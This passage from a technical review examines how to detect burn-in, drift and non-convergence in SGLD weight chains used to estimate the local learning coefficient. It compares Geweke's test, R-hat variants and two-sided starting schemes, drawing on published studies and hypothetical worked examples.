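Without noise, every further cut reduces the spread of the retained losses faster than it reduces their number, so White's rule and the √N version both cut at the latest point allowed. With noise, White's rule cuts at about 2,000 steps because the remaining drift adds too little to the spread to justify discarding more data. The √N version gives the drift more weight and cuts much later.

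Chodera's method behaves differently because the correlations in a drifting curve last for a fairly constant fraction of the remaining run. Without noise, the effective sample size is about 4 for the whole run and falls to about 3 after a long cut, so the method discards nothing. With noise, the remaining drift eventually becomes weaker than the random error in a single estimated correlation. The sum of correlations then stops after a few lags, and the apparent effective sample size jumps from a few dozen to tens of thousands. A researcher would get a very small error bar around an estimate that is barely half the true LLC.

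Reverse cumulative averaging has trouble starting on the noiseless curve because any short final stretch is almost a straight line, so its values are spread evenly instead of following a Gaussian. With noise, nearly the whole run looks Gaussian, and the method extends the stretch it accepts as equilibrated almost to the beginning.

These calculations leave out the chain's random movement, which would make the cuts vary between chains. But no burn-in could give the correct LLC here, because the expected trace never rises above 16.3.

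*Best Practices for Alchemical Free Energy Calculations* warns that if a run is too short or contains slow processes, automatic detection may select the final portion of the run and still give a biased average. As a rule of thumb, the guide recommends that the whole run be at least about 20 times as long as the detected burn-in. The 200-direction example falls slightly short of this, since its best burn-in of 1,540 steps would require a run of about 31,000 steps.

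Requiring the run to be at least 20 times as long as its burn-in rules out late cuts, such as those at 65 and 90 per cent in the table, but it doesn't help when noise hides the slow drift. White's cut at 2 per cent passes easily because the run is 50 times as long as the burn-in. The three-direction example could also pass wrongly if only the stiff direction's climb is visible above the noise.

Clark and colleagues found the same weakness when they kept only the first 0.2 nanoseconds of their artificial series. At that length, the best cut was past the middle of every series and usually close to the end. By another rule of thumb, a cut past the middle is a sign that the run has not equilibrated. But for four of the five complexes, all nine versions cut mostly in the first quarter. Most versions typically cut past the middle only for PDE2A, whose large, fast transient dominated the series.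 A late cut is therefore a reason to run the chain longer, but the chain may not have equilibrated even when the cut is early.

### What researchers discard from weight chains

In published work on weight chains, researchers usually set the burn-in by hand. Lau and colleagues discarded 90 per cent of each chain in their experiments on deep linear networks, as did *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024). Carroll and colleagues chose theirs by looking at loss traces. They used shorter chains, with 500 burn-in steps and 1,000 draws, while searching for sampler settings. Cai requires the researcher to fix which steps to keep before looking at the losses, which prevents them from choosing a cut because it gives a convenient answer.

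Related uses of SGLD handle burn-in similarly. *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift* (2026) samples around trained networks that classify sleep stages. It uses burn-in to remove "the clearest initialization transient" and cautions that this is not meant as evidence of convergence.

| Study | Discarded | Run length divided by burn-in |
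|---|---|---|
| Lau and colleagues, deep linear networks | 90% | 1.1 |
| Carroll and colleagues | 2,500 of 4,000 steps | 1.6 |
| *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift* | 1,000 of 3,000 blocks | 3 |
| Cai, small test losses | 30% | 3.3 |
| Cullen and colleagues | 100 of 700 steps | 7 |

None of these runs is 20 times as long as its burn-in, but they may still have equilibrated. The guide's factor of 20 applies to a burn-in detected from the data, and someone who discards 90 per cent of a run as a precaution may be cutting long after the transient has ended. Discarding that much does leave little of the run for checking whether the trace is stationary.

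Other papers give the choice even less attention. Cullen and colleagues describe 100 to 500 steps as typical and advise checking the traces. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026), which looks for unusual inputs by correlating their losses along a chain, treats burn-in as optional and uses a single chain. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) lists step sizes and localization strengths for its chains of 400 to 2,000 steps, but no burn-in with them.

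Three literature searches in December 2026 found no paper that applies White's rule, Chodera's method or reverse cumulative averaging to LLC chains. They would be easy to try, since the programs need only the loss traces that researchers already record. The √N version is the best starting point because it worked on the widest range of artificial series and handles mini-batch noise better than White's original.

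Averaging the traces of several chains from the same w* before choosing the cut would make their shared climb easier to detect, but it does not fix every method's faults. In *Automated Adaptive Absolute Binding Free Energy Calculations*, Chodera's method often discarded a substantial amount of data when there was no obvious transient, even when applied to the average of several runs. A paired t-test across the runs rarely did this, and its estimates were closer to those from long reference simulations in every case compared.

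The cut should depend on more than the loss. When Oliveira and colleagues need both gas uptake and energy, they analyse the two separately and use the later cut, because the two can equilibrate at different times. For a weight chain, the squared distance from w* could serve as the second quantity, and a large gap between the two cuts would be a reason to run the chain longer.

Choosing the burn-in separately for each checkpoint could add scatter to a curve over training, especially if the selection method is erratic. One alternative is to find the burn-in for a sample of checkpoints and apply the longest to all checkpoints, if that leaves enough of each chain.

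Doubling the chain's length is a further check. If the trace contains a transient followed by a stationary stretch, the detected burn-in should stay at roughly the same step. Oliveira and colleagues found this with pyMSER when they analysed a shortened version of their water series. On the many-timescale trace with noise, the cut from White's rule would move from about step 2,000 to about step 4,000, because the drift looks much the same at every length.

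## Testing a trace for drift

Most burn-in algorithms return a cut even for a trace that never levels off, so the researcher still has to check whether the remaining losses drift. Several statistical tests do this, but their results are hard to interpret for weight chains because even a serious drift can be very slow.

### Early mean against late mean

The best-known test comes from Geweke (1991), in *Evaluating the Accuracy of Sampling-Based Approaches to the Calculation of Posterior Moments*. After burn-in, the researcher compares the mean of the first 10 per cent of the trace (A) with the mean of the last 50 per cent (B):

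Z = (mean of A − mean of B) / √( S_A/n_A + S_B/n_B )

n_A and n_B are the numbers of losses in the two stretches. S is the spectral density at frequency zero. It equals σ²g, the variance of the losses times their statistical inefficiency, so the denominator is the standard error of the difference, accounting for autocorrelation. For a long trace at equilibrium, Z lies between −2 and 2 about 95 per cent of the time. A loss that is still rising makes Z negative.

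*Convergence Tests for Transdimensional Markov Chains in Geoscience Imaging* (2019) applies the test to chains that reconstruct underground structures. It splits the first half of a chain into up to 100 intervals and compares each with the whole second half. One single-number summary of the model stayed within the limits throughout, while other summaries had major outliers until iteration 5,000, so the result depends on which quantity the researcher tests.

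The test also depends on the estimate of S. *Sampling random graphs with specified degree sequences* (2021) warns that the test is very sensitive to the window used for that estimate. Mini-batch noise makes a suitable window harder to choose.

In the discussion printed with Geweke (1992), in *Accuracy of Sample Based Approaches*, Polson and Roberts point out that a chain can wrongly pass the test if it starts close to the true average but far from the stationary distribution. Individual weights have this problem. In a quadratic well, their average equals w* from the first step, and only their spread has to grow. Gelman and Rubin add that a single run may not reveal very slow correlations.

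*Convergence diagnostics for Markov chain Monte Carlo* (Roy, 2019) describes a slow sampler for a simple exponential distribution. After 1,000 iterations, Z was 0.605, which clearly passes the test. Even a run of more than 300,000 iterations gave an average of 0.778 instead of the true value of 1.

### Stationarity tests and paired t-tests

The KPSS test uses the whole trace. It subtracts the mean from every loss and keeps a running sum of the deviations. Positive and negative deviations keep cancelling in a stationary trace, but if the trace drifts, the early deviations mostly share one sign and the sum grows large. The test rejects stationarity if the average square of this sum is too large relative to σ²g. The Heidelberger–Welch test, which Roy also describes, uses essentially the same statistic. It discards a further tenth of the chain after each failure and stops once half is gone.

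The augmented Dickey–Fuller test starts from the opposite assumption, that the series is a random walk with no tendency to return to an average. A series passes only if the data contradict that assumption.

Klebes, Finnigan and colleagues (2020), in *The Role of Chemical Heterogeneity in Surfactant Adsorption at Solid-Liquid Interfaces*, used both tests on simulations of detergent-like molecules settling on a surface. When a series failed either test, they discarded more of its early data and tested again. They caution that some averages from series that passed may still be inaccurate, because some of the molecules form clusters that only occasionally collide with the surface, and a run may contain too few collisions.

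A weight chain could pass the Dickey–Fuller test for a similar reason, even while its soft directions are still spreading. Its stiff directions return quickly to their average and mini-batch noise reverses almost at once, so the loss does not resemble a random walk.

With several runs, a paired t-test can check for drift without estimating autocorrelation. For each run, the researcher subtracts the early mean from the late mean. If the K differences have mean d and standard deviation s, the test statistic is d/(s/√K). *Automated Adaptive Absolute Binding Free Energy Calculations* applies this test to five runs of each drug-binding simulation, comparing the first 10 per cent of the data with the last 50 per cent, as Geweke does. It repeats the test after discarding 17, 33 and 50 per cent of the data, and accepts the first cut with a p-value above 0.05. The method removed the marked transients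 in two of the five test systems and discarded nothing in the other three.

The paired test suits weight chains because they all start at w* and climb in the same way. Each chain should use a different order of mini-batches, since a series of harder batches late in every chain would look like drift. A p-value above 0.05 means only that the test found too little evidence of drift. Adding chains makes the test more sensitive. Trying more cuts raises the chance of a false pass.

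Many physicists set a tolerance for drift. For a polymer in water, *Protein-like dynamical transition of hydrated polymer chains* (2020) requires the density to drift by less than 0.002 grams per cubic centimetre, about 0.2 per cent of the density of water, over 20 nanoseconds. *PolyJarvis* (2026), an automated system for simulating plastics, checks the drift of the density, the total energy and each separate energy term. If more sampling could fix a failed check, the program extends the run, up to a limit. It excludes any sample that still fails an essential check.

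### The same drift can be trivial or serious

A significance test compares the drift in a trace with the noise, and the noise in an average shrinks as the trace gets longer. A negligible drift can therefore be statistically significant in a long trace, and the test can miss a drift that matters in a short one.

A hypothetical network has 100 stiff directions that relax in 300 steps and 100 soft ones that relax in 100,000. With the sampler settings of Carroll and colleagues, the stiff directions contribute 50 to the LLC and the soft ones eventually add 47.5. Eight chains run for 4,000 steps, of which the first 2,500 are burn-in. The expected LLC estimate rises by about 0.5 between the two stretches that Geweke's test compares. Random movement alone would typically shift the difference by 2.8, so a correctly calculated Z would be only about −0.2. Yet the average estimate is 51.5, just over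 half the true value of 97.5.

Suppose the network has only the stiff directions, and the estimate drifts by 0.5, or 1 per cent, for a harmless reason such as a slight numerical error. This drift reaches a Z of 2 if each of the eight chains keeps about 720,000 steps.

An incorrect standard error can also produce extreme Z values without any drift. In a single equilibrated chain with these stiff directions and 1,500 retained steps, the two means typically differ by 8 in LLC units. A program that treats the draws as independent calculates a standard error of about 0.6 for this difference, so it typically reports a Z of around +13 or −13.

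### Extreme Geweke values around small transformers

Carroll and colleagues applied Geweke's test to the chains they ran around small transformers. Each input to these networks contains examples of one linear relationship, which the network has to infer to predict the next value. Carroll and colleagues varied M, the number of different relationships in the training data, across training runs. Networks trained on few relationships largely memorise them, while networks trained on many learn a general method called ridge regression.

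Most of the chains had Geweke values well outside the range from −2 to 2. Carroll and colleagues attribute this to tiny trends among tightly clustered losses, and they introduced another measure, the relative percentage difference:

RPD = 100% × (mean of last 50% − mean of first 10%) / overall mean

It was below 1 per cent at 16 of the 25 checkpoints they examined and below 2 per cent at 22. The exceptions were the ones whose traces also looked less settled. Based on these figures and the traces, they judged that the trends had no practical importance and disregarded the extreme Geweke values. They also compared the chains using R-hat and checked that the estimates did not depend on the step size.

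A percentage tolerance is closer to what a researcher wants to know than Z is, and physicists routinely use such tolerances. A large Z does not measure how wrong the LLC is, and it may not even be good evidence of drift if the standard error is too small.

However, the relative percentage difference has no error bar. In the 200-direction example above, its expected value is just under 1 per cent, but chance would typically move it by more than 5 percentage points. It also understates drift in the LLC if the means are those of the raw loss, because they include the loss at w*, which the LLC estimate subtracts. If the loss at w* is half the mean loss, a 1 per cent drift in the loss is a 2 per cent drift in the LLC.

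The checkpoints whose traces had not settled also matter for the paper's argument. Carroll and colleagues describe the final checkpoints of the low-M runs as "still underconverged". Their explanation of training requires the memorising solution to have a lower LLC than ridge regression when M is very small and a higher one when M is moderate. They test this by estimating the LLCs of fully trained networks, and the estimates cross as M grows. If the low-M traces were still rising, the true LLCs are higher than reported and the crossing should come at a smaller M. The general pattern could still hold, but running longer chains at those checkpoints would be the obvious test.

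### How far a drifting chain still has to go

The most serious problem is that a trace with a small drift can still have far to rise. For directions that share one relaxation time, the remaining rise is the current rise per step multiplied by that time. The table assumes chains like those of Carroll and colleagues and an RPD of 1 per cent, calculated on the LLC estimate. Rises are percentages of the mean estimate.

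| Relaxation time of the drifting directions (steps) | Rise still to come after step 4,000 | Rise between steps 4,000 and 40,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 10,000 | 8.7% | 8.5% |
| 100,000 | 94% | 29% |

Carroll and colleagues' published measure is the same in the first and last rows. Their decision would be entirely justified in the first row, but in the last row the LLC estimate is about half what it should be.

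As long as the loss does not curve downwards, the Gaussian penalty limits the relaxation time to 1/(εγ) steps. With their settings that limit is 2 million steps, which is too long to rule out the last row. A stronger penalty can make a short chain sufficient. Hoogland and colleagues report ε = 0.001 and γ = 100 for their two-layer language model, which limits the relaxation time to about 20 steps, so their 200-step chains are at least ten relaxation times long. However, the stronger penalty also changes the distribution they sample.

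The 1,500 retained steps are too few to extrapolate from reliably. The rise slows by about 7 per cent between the first and second halves of those steps if the relaxation time is 10,000 steps, and by less than 1 per cent if it is 100,000. Such a small change in the rate is impossible to measure when the rise itself is barely visible.

To distinguish the cases, one can run a longer chain, record the average loss near steps 4,000, 8,000, 16,000 and 32,000, and compare the increases from each point to the next. If the increases shrink quickly, the chain is approaching equilibrium and extrapolation becomes reasonable. If they stay about equal, the network has a wide range of curvatures, and the trace does not show where the rise will end. If they grow, the main relaxation time is still longer than the chain.

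This would be practical for a few checkpoints, since Carroll and colleagues needed only about an hour on one Google TPU chip to estimate the LLCs for a whole training run. A first step that takes less compute is to calculate the RPD of the squared distance from w*. In the 200-direction example, the RPD is about 29 per cent for the squared distance and just under 1 per cent for the LLC, although perfectly flat directions could also cause such a gap.

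### Running averages and failed traces

Researchers can also look for drift in the running LLC estimate that Hoogland and colleagues plot. The program updates it after each step:

λ̂_t = λ̂_(t−1) + (1/t) · [ nβ · (L_t − L(w*)) − λ̂_(t−1) ]

Hoogland and colleagues show this estimate for individual chains together with the average across chains, and they link three kinds of failure to their causes:

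- The estimate explodes because the gradient term is too large and the sampler becomes numerically unstable.
- The estimate keeps rising until the chain ends because the step size is too small.
- The estimate falls because the penalty is too weak and the chain escapes to a region of lower loss.

These plots are useful for choosing sampler settings, since each failure suggests which setting to change. They are much less useful for detecting slow drift, because the factor 1/t makes the estimate less and less sensitive to new losses.

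The running average can look level while the loss is plainly falling. Suppose the loss, in LLC units, rises in a straight line from 0 to 100 over the first 1,000 steps, then falls steadily as the chain moves into a region of lower loss. Between steps 3,000 and 5,000, it falls from 87 to 73. The low losses from the start of the chain still pull the average down, but less with each step, which offsets the later fall. The running average therefore stays between 78.9 and 80 over those 2,000 steps, which would look like a convincing plateau.

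A sudden escape is also easy to miss in a running average. If a chain stays level at 100 and then drops to 50 for the last 500 of its 5,000 steps, the running average falls by only 5. Roy recommends the plain trace for judging whether a chain is stationary and mentions running averages only for deciding when to stop. For weight chains, averaging the raw loss over consecutive blocks of a few hundred steps removes most of the mini-batch noise without mixing early losses into later ones.

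## Comparing several chains

Besides testing for drift within a single trace, researchers can run several chains and check whether they agree, usually with a statistic called R-hat. When sampling network weights, how useful this check is depends mainly on where the chains start.

### R-hat and its thresholds

Suppose a researcher keeps N draws from each of K chains. For any recorded quantity, such as the loss, "within" is the variance of the draws inside a chain, averaged over the chains, and "between" is the variance of the K chain means. Then

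R-hat = √( (N − 1)/N + between/within )

If the chains occupy different regions, their means differ widely and R-hat is well above 1. As each chain comes to cover the same distribution, R-hat falls towards 1.

The current standard version, split R-hat, cuts each chain in half and treats the halves as separate chains. Without the cut, chains that all drift in the same way would pass because their overall means agree. In *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization*, Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues (2019) found that even split R-hat misses some obvious failures. In one test with four chains of 1,000 draws, one chain had only a third of the variance of the others, yet R-hat stayed well under 1.1 because the means agreed. They recommend replacing each draw with its rank among all draws and converting the ranks to a normal scale, which limits the influence of extreme values. They also fold the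 draws, replacing each with its distance from the median, so that differences in spread show up as differences in means.

Gelman and Rubin originally accepted R-hat values up to 1.1. Vehtari and colleagues found that R-hat can fall below 1.1 well before the chains converge, so they recommend running at least four chains and requiring a value below 1.01. *Accelerating Discovery* (2026), a paper on reusing particle-physics results, treats values below 1.01 as excellent convergence and values of 1.1 or more as a sign of insufficient sampling.

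For chains at equilibrium, the ratio of between-chain to within-chain variance is roughly one divided by the effective sample size of a single chain. An R-hat threshold of 1.01 therefore requires about 50 independent draws in each half-chain, and 1.1 requires about five. Short chains can fail the threshold even when they have equilibrated. In *For how many iterations should we run Markov chain Monte Carlo?*, Margossian and Gelman (2023) fitted a model of an influenza outbreak five times with four chains. With 1,000 draws per chain, R-hat was 1.00 every time. With ten draws per chain, it ranged from 0.95 to 1.22, although the burn-in was the same and the chains were nearly stationary.

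*Equilibration and analysis of first-principles molecular dynamics simulations of water* (Dawson and Gygi, 2018) evaluates two ways to estimate equilibration time: R-hat, which needs several runs, and White's marginal standard error rule, which needs only one. The study used 32 independent simulations of 64 water molecules, each 58 picoseconds long, with forces calculated from quantum mechanics. Even with all 32 runs, the diffusion coefficient and the average number of hydrogen bonds remained significantly uncertain. The diffusion coefficient also varied between runs of a simpler classical model after long equilibration, so a longer burn-in alone would probably not remove the scatter. The simulation package a3fe includes R-hat among its recommended equilibration checks, along with a paired t-test and a version of Geweke's test.

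### Why the starting points have to differ

*Nested R-hat* (Margossian, Hoffman and colleagues, 2021) divides the variance between chain means into two parts. The nonstationary variance measures how much a chain's expected mean depends on its starting point. It falls to zero as the influence of the starting point fades, in simple cases at the same rate as the squared bias. The persistent variance is the random scatter that remains in any chain of finite length. Only the nonstationary part is evidence about burn-in. If every chain starts at the same point, that part is zero from the first step, however large the bias is.

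R-hat therefore requires starting points more spread out than the target distribution. Suppose the target has two equal, well-separated peaks and all four chains start near the left one. Each chain explores that peak thoroughly, R-hat is 1.00, and every chain's mean is wrong by half the distance between the peaks. If each chain instead starts near a randomly chosen peak, the chance that all four start near the same one is still 1 in 8. With ten chains, the chance is 1 in 512.

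Nested R-hat isolates the nonstationary variance by running M chains from each of several starting points. It compares the averages of these groups:

nested R-hat = √( 1 + variance between group means / variance within groups )

Averaging M chains divides the persistent variance by M but leaves the nonstationary variance unchanged. For a curved two-parameter test distribution, Margossian and colleagues reached their target precision with 512 chains and one draw from each. Ordinary R-hat can stay above 1.01 for such short chains, but nested R-hat was close to 1 when the chains were split into four groups of 128.

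Margossian and colleagues also calculate how widely the starting points must be spread when the target is Gaussian. In one case, 16 chains begin at each starting point, the starting points are centred three standard deviations from the target's mean, and the burn-in is accepted once the variance ratio is at most 0.1. The starting points then need a standard deviation at least 4.1 times the target's to guarantee that the squared bias is below 2 per cent of the target's variance. A wider spread makes the check more reliable but lengthens the burn-in.

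### Hot and cold starts

Physicists who simulate the forces between quarks on a grid often start runs from two extremes. *Multiscale Monte Carlo equilibration* (2015) defines a cold start as a perfectly ordered arrangement of the fields and a hot start as a random one. If runs from both reach the same average, the starting point probably no longer matters.

In *Properties of the quantum vacuum in non-abelian gauge theories* (2026), the hot and cold runs reached the same average energy after about 100 steps and fluctuated around it for thousands more. The two runs can settle at different speeds. *The Casimir Effect in Non-Abelian Gauge Theories on the Lattice* (2025) reports that the cold start settled sooner, although both eventually gave the same result.

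Near a phase transition, chains from one kind of start can get trapped. *Quantum phase transition of high dimensional Yang-Mills theories* (2015) describes six-dimensional simulations in which the cold start spent a long time in a false vacuum, a state that looks stable but is not the true equilibrium. Even ten cold starts could have agreed on the wrong value, whereas the hot start reached the correct one almost immediately. On the other side of the transition, the hot start got trapped instead.

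### Two estimates that meet

Bhatt and Young devised a two-sided test for spin glasses, which are models of magnets whose atoms interact with random strengths and signs. Each atom has a spin that points up or down. The test estimates one quantity, the spin-glass susceptibility, in two ways. *Interacting Two-Level Systems as a Source of 1/f Charge Noise* (2023) applies it to a grid of 256 spins:

1. Run two copies with the same interactions from different random starting points for t₀ steps.
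2. Over the following steps, compare each copy with its own arrangement at step t₀. If few spins have flipped, the arrangements are nearly identical, so this estimate starts near 256, which is too high.
3. At the same times, compare the two copies with each other. Random starts have almost nothing in common, so this estimate starts near 1, which is too low.
4. Average over 200 sets of random interactions, increase t₀ roughly threefold, and repeat until the two estimates agree.

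The estimate from each copy's own past falls while the estimate from the two copies rises. Once the two estimates differ by less than 5 per cent at three consecutive values of t₀, the paper uses the next value as the equilibration time. It uses 100,000 steps at high temperatures and 10 million at the lowest temperature.

Katzgraber, Palassini and Young needed a different test in *Monte Carlo Simulations of Spin Glasses at Low Temperatures* because their copies exchanged temperatures during the run (parallel tempering). They used an exact relation, valid when the interaction strengths are Gaussian, between the energy and the link overlap, which measures how similarly neighbouring spins align in two copies. When the copies start from random states, the measured overlap is too low and the value calculated from the energy is too high. Once the two values agreed, neither changed in longer runs.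 They also checked that the whole distribution of another quantity had stopped changing.

This test can expose a very slow sampler. In *Introduction to Monte Carlo Methods* (2009), the two values agreed after about 300 steps with parallel tempering, but ordinary Monte Carlo had not equilibrated after 100,000. *The Phase Transitions in a p spin Glass Model* (2026) still uses this kind of test. However, *Spin glasses in the non-extensive regime* (2012) says only that the values "very plausibly" converge from opposite sides, and it limits this conclusion to the energy and link overlap. Other quantities may take longer to equilibrate.

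### Chains that climb together from w*

Weight chains normally all start from the trained weights, which is equivalent to a cold start. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) applies the flat-trace rule and also rejects sampler settings if independent chains level off at different values. Different levels are good evidence of a problem, but equal levels are much weaker evidence of equilibrium, because chains from the same start climb together.

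A hypothetical network has 100 stiff directions that relax in 300 steps and 200 soft ones that relax in 1.5 million. Its equilibrium LLC estimate is 73.1 with the sampler settings of Carroll and colleagues. Eight chains run from w* for 110,000 steps, of which the first 10,000 are burn-in. Their average estimate is 50.9, with a standard error of about 0.2. The table gives approximate R-hat values, assuming no mini-batch noise.

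| Recorded quantity | Whole chains | Split chains |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 1.003 | 1.007 |
| Squared distance from w* | 1.015 | 2.0 |

The loss passes the 1.01 threshold even though every chain's LLC estimate is about 30 per cent too low. Splitting the chains reveals the increase in squared distance, which is much larger relative to its random fluctuations than the change in the loss is.

Mini-batch noise makes agreement in the loss even less informative, because it adds a lot of variance within chains and very little between their means. Suppose eight chains each keep 1,500 steps, and the same stiff directions produce the loss. Split R-hat is about 1.4 for the noiseless loss, which correctly shows that the chains contain too few independent draws. If real movement makes up only 0.9 per cent of the trace's variance, as in the earlier single-batch example, R-hat falls to 1.002. A chain that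 never moved from w* would also pass. Researchers should therefore compute R-hat from the loss on a large fixed dataset, or at least from averages over blocks of steps.

Bhatt and Young's idea also suggests a check that works when every chain starts at w*. It compares how far each of two chains moves between steps t₀ and 2t₀ with how far apart they are at step 2t₀. While the chains spread freely, the squared distance between them is four times the squared distance each has moved. At equilibrium, the two squared distances are equal, provided t₀ is long enough that a chain's position at step 2t₀ no longer depends on its position at step t₀.

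In a single quadratic direction, this ratio is 2.4 when t₀ is one relaxation time and 1.09 when t₀ is five relaxation times. In the example above, the ratio would still be about 3.9 at the end of the run. Perfectly flat directions can also keep it high, as with the squared distance from w*.

### Starting some chains further out

A two-sided test for weight chains starts half the chains at w* and the other half at w* plus Gaussian noise. All the chains use the same target distribution and sampler settings, including a penalty centred on w*. After burn-in, the researcher compares the two groups' average loss and average squared distance from w*. If the noise is wide enough, the group started at w* approaches equilibrium from below and the other group approaches it from above.

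The two groups of chains have to start on opposite sides of the equilibrium loss, so starting every chain from the wide distribution would not work. With 200 stiff directions at twice their equilibrium variance, the loss starts at about 200 ± 20 in LLC units, compared with 100 ± 10 at equilibrium. Nearly all the chains would therefore start too high and fall together.

The Gaussian penalty provides a natural width for the noise. Margossian and Gelman recommend drawing starting points from the prior, the distribution before the data have any influence, and the penalty acts as the prior here. Its variance is 1/γ in every direction, which is at least as large as the equilibrium variance in a quadratic well, 1/(nβh + γ). In the example with 200 soft directions, chains from this wide start would give an estimate of about 79.7, while those started at w* give 50.9. The correct value, 73.1, lies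 between them, and the gap shows that neither group has equilibrated.

If the upper group starts with less noise, the two groups can agree before they have equilibrated. With a noise standard deviation of 0.5, for example, the upper group starts far too wide along the stiff directions but still far too narrow along the soft ones. Its loss begins high and falls quickly, and both groups soon give an estimate of about 51. The upper group therefore has to start wide along the soft directions, which a high initial loss does not guarantee. The squared distance would still be rising in both groups, which would show that they had not equilibrated.

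Spreading the chains' starting points widely enough may destroy what a real network has learned. With γ = 0.01, the penalty's standard deviation is 10 per weight, which would do so. With the γ of 100 that Hoogland and colleagues used, the standard deviation is 0.1, which is more practical but may still be too large for some networks. A displaced chain can also land in another basin, a separate region of low loss, and settle at a different loss there.

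Such a disagreement is hard to interpret because the LLC is supposed to describe the region around w*. If the gap keeps shrinking when both groups run for longer, slow equilibration is the likely cause. If the groups stay at different levels, a barrier may separate them, and the displaced chains may be mostly irrelevant to the local estimate. Reducing the noise or increasing γ makes chains less likely to reach another basin, but a larger γ also changes the distribution being sampled.

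Running the second group from w* at a lower inverse temperature first is a gentler way to widen the start. Dividing nβ by four allows a step size four times as large, so the chain spreads four times as fast along the soft directions while avoiding very high loss. In the example, the chain would still need about 800,000 steps to spread beyond its normal equilibrium width. The full test is therefore most practical for small networks, strong penalties, or a few representative checkpoints.

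### Agreement in predictions and in weights

Researchers in Bayesian deep learning, who average predictions over many sampled weight settings, have found that chains agree much better in their predictions than in their weights. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) used 512 specialised processors to run Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which simulates a particle moving through weight space, on the full dataset. R-hat was below 1.1 for about 91 per cent of the predicted probabilities in image classification and 98 per cent in film-review classification. Most weights also had small R-hat values, but some had very large ones, so the chains were sampling different distributions in weight space.

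Symmetry explains part of this difference. *Connecting the Dots* (Sommer, Wimmer and colleagues, 2024) points out that many weight settings compute exactly the same function, for instance when two hidden units are swapped. Chains around different copies of one solution therefore give the same predictions even though their weights differ. Chains that stay near one w* should rarely reach distant copies, but they can still spread along continuous symmetries, such as making one layer's weights larger and the next layer's smaller.

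Agreement in predictions is not enough for an LLC estimate. In the example with 200 soft directions, an output that each direction affects in proportion to its effect on the loss would have an R-hat of only about 1.01, because movement along the soft directions has barely changed it so far. R-hat for displacement along a soft direction would be about 1.9. Comparing predictions is a good test when predictions are the goal, but for the LLC, researchers also need to check the soft directions, even though some of the movement there may be harmless.

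Sommer and colleagues also found that many samplers got stuck near their starting points almost immediately, especially in networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs. Extending the burn-in from 10,000 to as many as 100,000 steps rarely improved performance. The team instead starts chains from separately trained networks and proposes new convergence checks that account for differences between layers.

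*Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles* (2025) continues this approach with a faster sampler. The paper uses chainwise R-hat, which here splits each chain into four pieces and compares them. The new sampler clearly improved the R-hat values, but all of them remained notably above both the 1.1 and 1.01 thresholds. The method allows some bias from short chains and trained starting points in exchange for more stable sampling.

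Chainwise R-hat suits a deliberately local chain because it does not require chains in different basins to agree. It is also more sensitive to steady drift than a comparison of two halves. For a noiseless trace that rises in a straight line, splitting the trace into two pieces gives an R-hat of 2.6, and splitting it into four gives 4.6. Like other drift tests, it should be computed for the squared distance as well as the loss. Rank-normalization helps for networks with a low LLC because their losses have a skewed distribution.

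Nested R-hat suits local chains only if the groups start at several points within the basin. If all the groups start at w*, it is close to 1 by construction. With 100 chains per group and one noiseless draw from each, it would typically be about 1.005 after the first step. Starting one group at w* and several at displaced points would make it a numerical version of the two-sided test, and it would likewise need a start that is wide along the soft directions.

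## Whether a settled chain samples the right distribution

A chain can stop changing and still give the wrong LLC, because SGLD with a fixed step size settles into a distribution that differs from the localized posterior. Fearnhead, Nemeth and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Monte Carlo for Bayesian Learning*, therefore distinguish convergence diagnostics such as R-hat, which test whether a chain has reached some stationary distribution, from bias diagnostics, which test whether that distribution is the intended one.

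In one example, the target has two peaks, at −2 and 2, but a coding error makes three chains sample a single peak at 0, where the target has almost no probability. The chains pass the R-hat check because they agree with one another.

Bias diagnostics use quantities whose average under the target is known in advance. The gradient of the log density, for instance, always averages zero. In the two-peak example, this check also fails to find the error, because the positive and negative gradients around 0 cancel. Weight chains also pass this check too easily, because in a quadratic well the gradient averages zero from the first step, before the chain has spread. Fearnhead and colleagues note that researchers use bias diagnostics much less than convergence diagnostics. Other bias diagnostics are more informative, and several are easy to compute for weight chains.

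### How step size and gradient noise widen the distribution

A fixed step size makes the variance in a quadratic direction too large by a factor of 1/(1 − εk/4), where k = nβh + γ, and mini-batch gradients increase it further. Suppose the gradients of individual examples vary with variance s² along this direction. The noise in nβ·∇L_m then has variance (nβ)²s²/m, and each SGLD step adds (ε/2)² times that amount to the variance ε that it adds on purpose. The equilibrium variance becomes

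v = (1/k) · (1 + q)/(1 − εk/4), where q = ε(nβ)²s²/(4m)

The direction's contribution to the LLC grows by the same factor. Both errors raise the estimate, while stopping too early lowers it, so a badly tuned chain can give a plausible LLC because its errors cancel.

The size of q depends mainly on the inverse temperature. If the loss is a negative log-likelihood and the network matches the true distribution of the data, standard theory gives s² = h at w*. With a weak penalty, q is then εk · nβ/(4m). At the nβ of about 22 that Hoogland and colleagues used for language models, q is about 5 per cent of εk, so at εk = 0.15 gradient noise adds less than 1 per cent to the variance. With an nβ of about 72,000 and the batches of 500 that Lau and colleagues used for deep linear networks, q would be 36 times εk, so even at εk = 0.02 the variance would be 72 per cent too large.

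This error was largely absent from the experiment with deep linear networks, because Lau and colleagues generated the training outputs with the network at w*. Every example then has zero gradient at w*, so the batch gradients differ only once the chain has moved away. Accurate estimates in that experiment are therefore weak evidence that the same settings would work on real data, where gradients at w* differ between examples.

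Brosse, Moulines and Durmus (2018), in *The promises and pitfalls of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, proved a general version of this result for smooth, strongly convex problems. They kept the batch size fixed and made the step size inversely proportional to the number of examples, as practitioners commonly do. As the dataset grows, the target narrows around the best parameters, but the stationary distribution of SGLD does not. It comes to resemble that of plain SGD, and the added noise makes little difference.

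They confirmed this in a two-parameter logistic regression with 100 to 100,000 examples, averaging 100 runs of each algorithm. The distance between the average parameters and the best ones fell in inverse proportion to the number of examples with full gradients, but levelled off with SGLD.

Brosse and colleagues also analyse a remedy, which subtracts the gradient at the best parameters on the same mini-batch. In a weight chain, the program would replace ∇L_m(w) with

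∇L_m(w) − ∇L_m(w*) + ∇L_n(w*)

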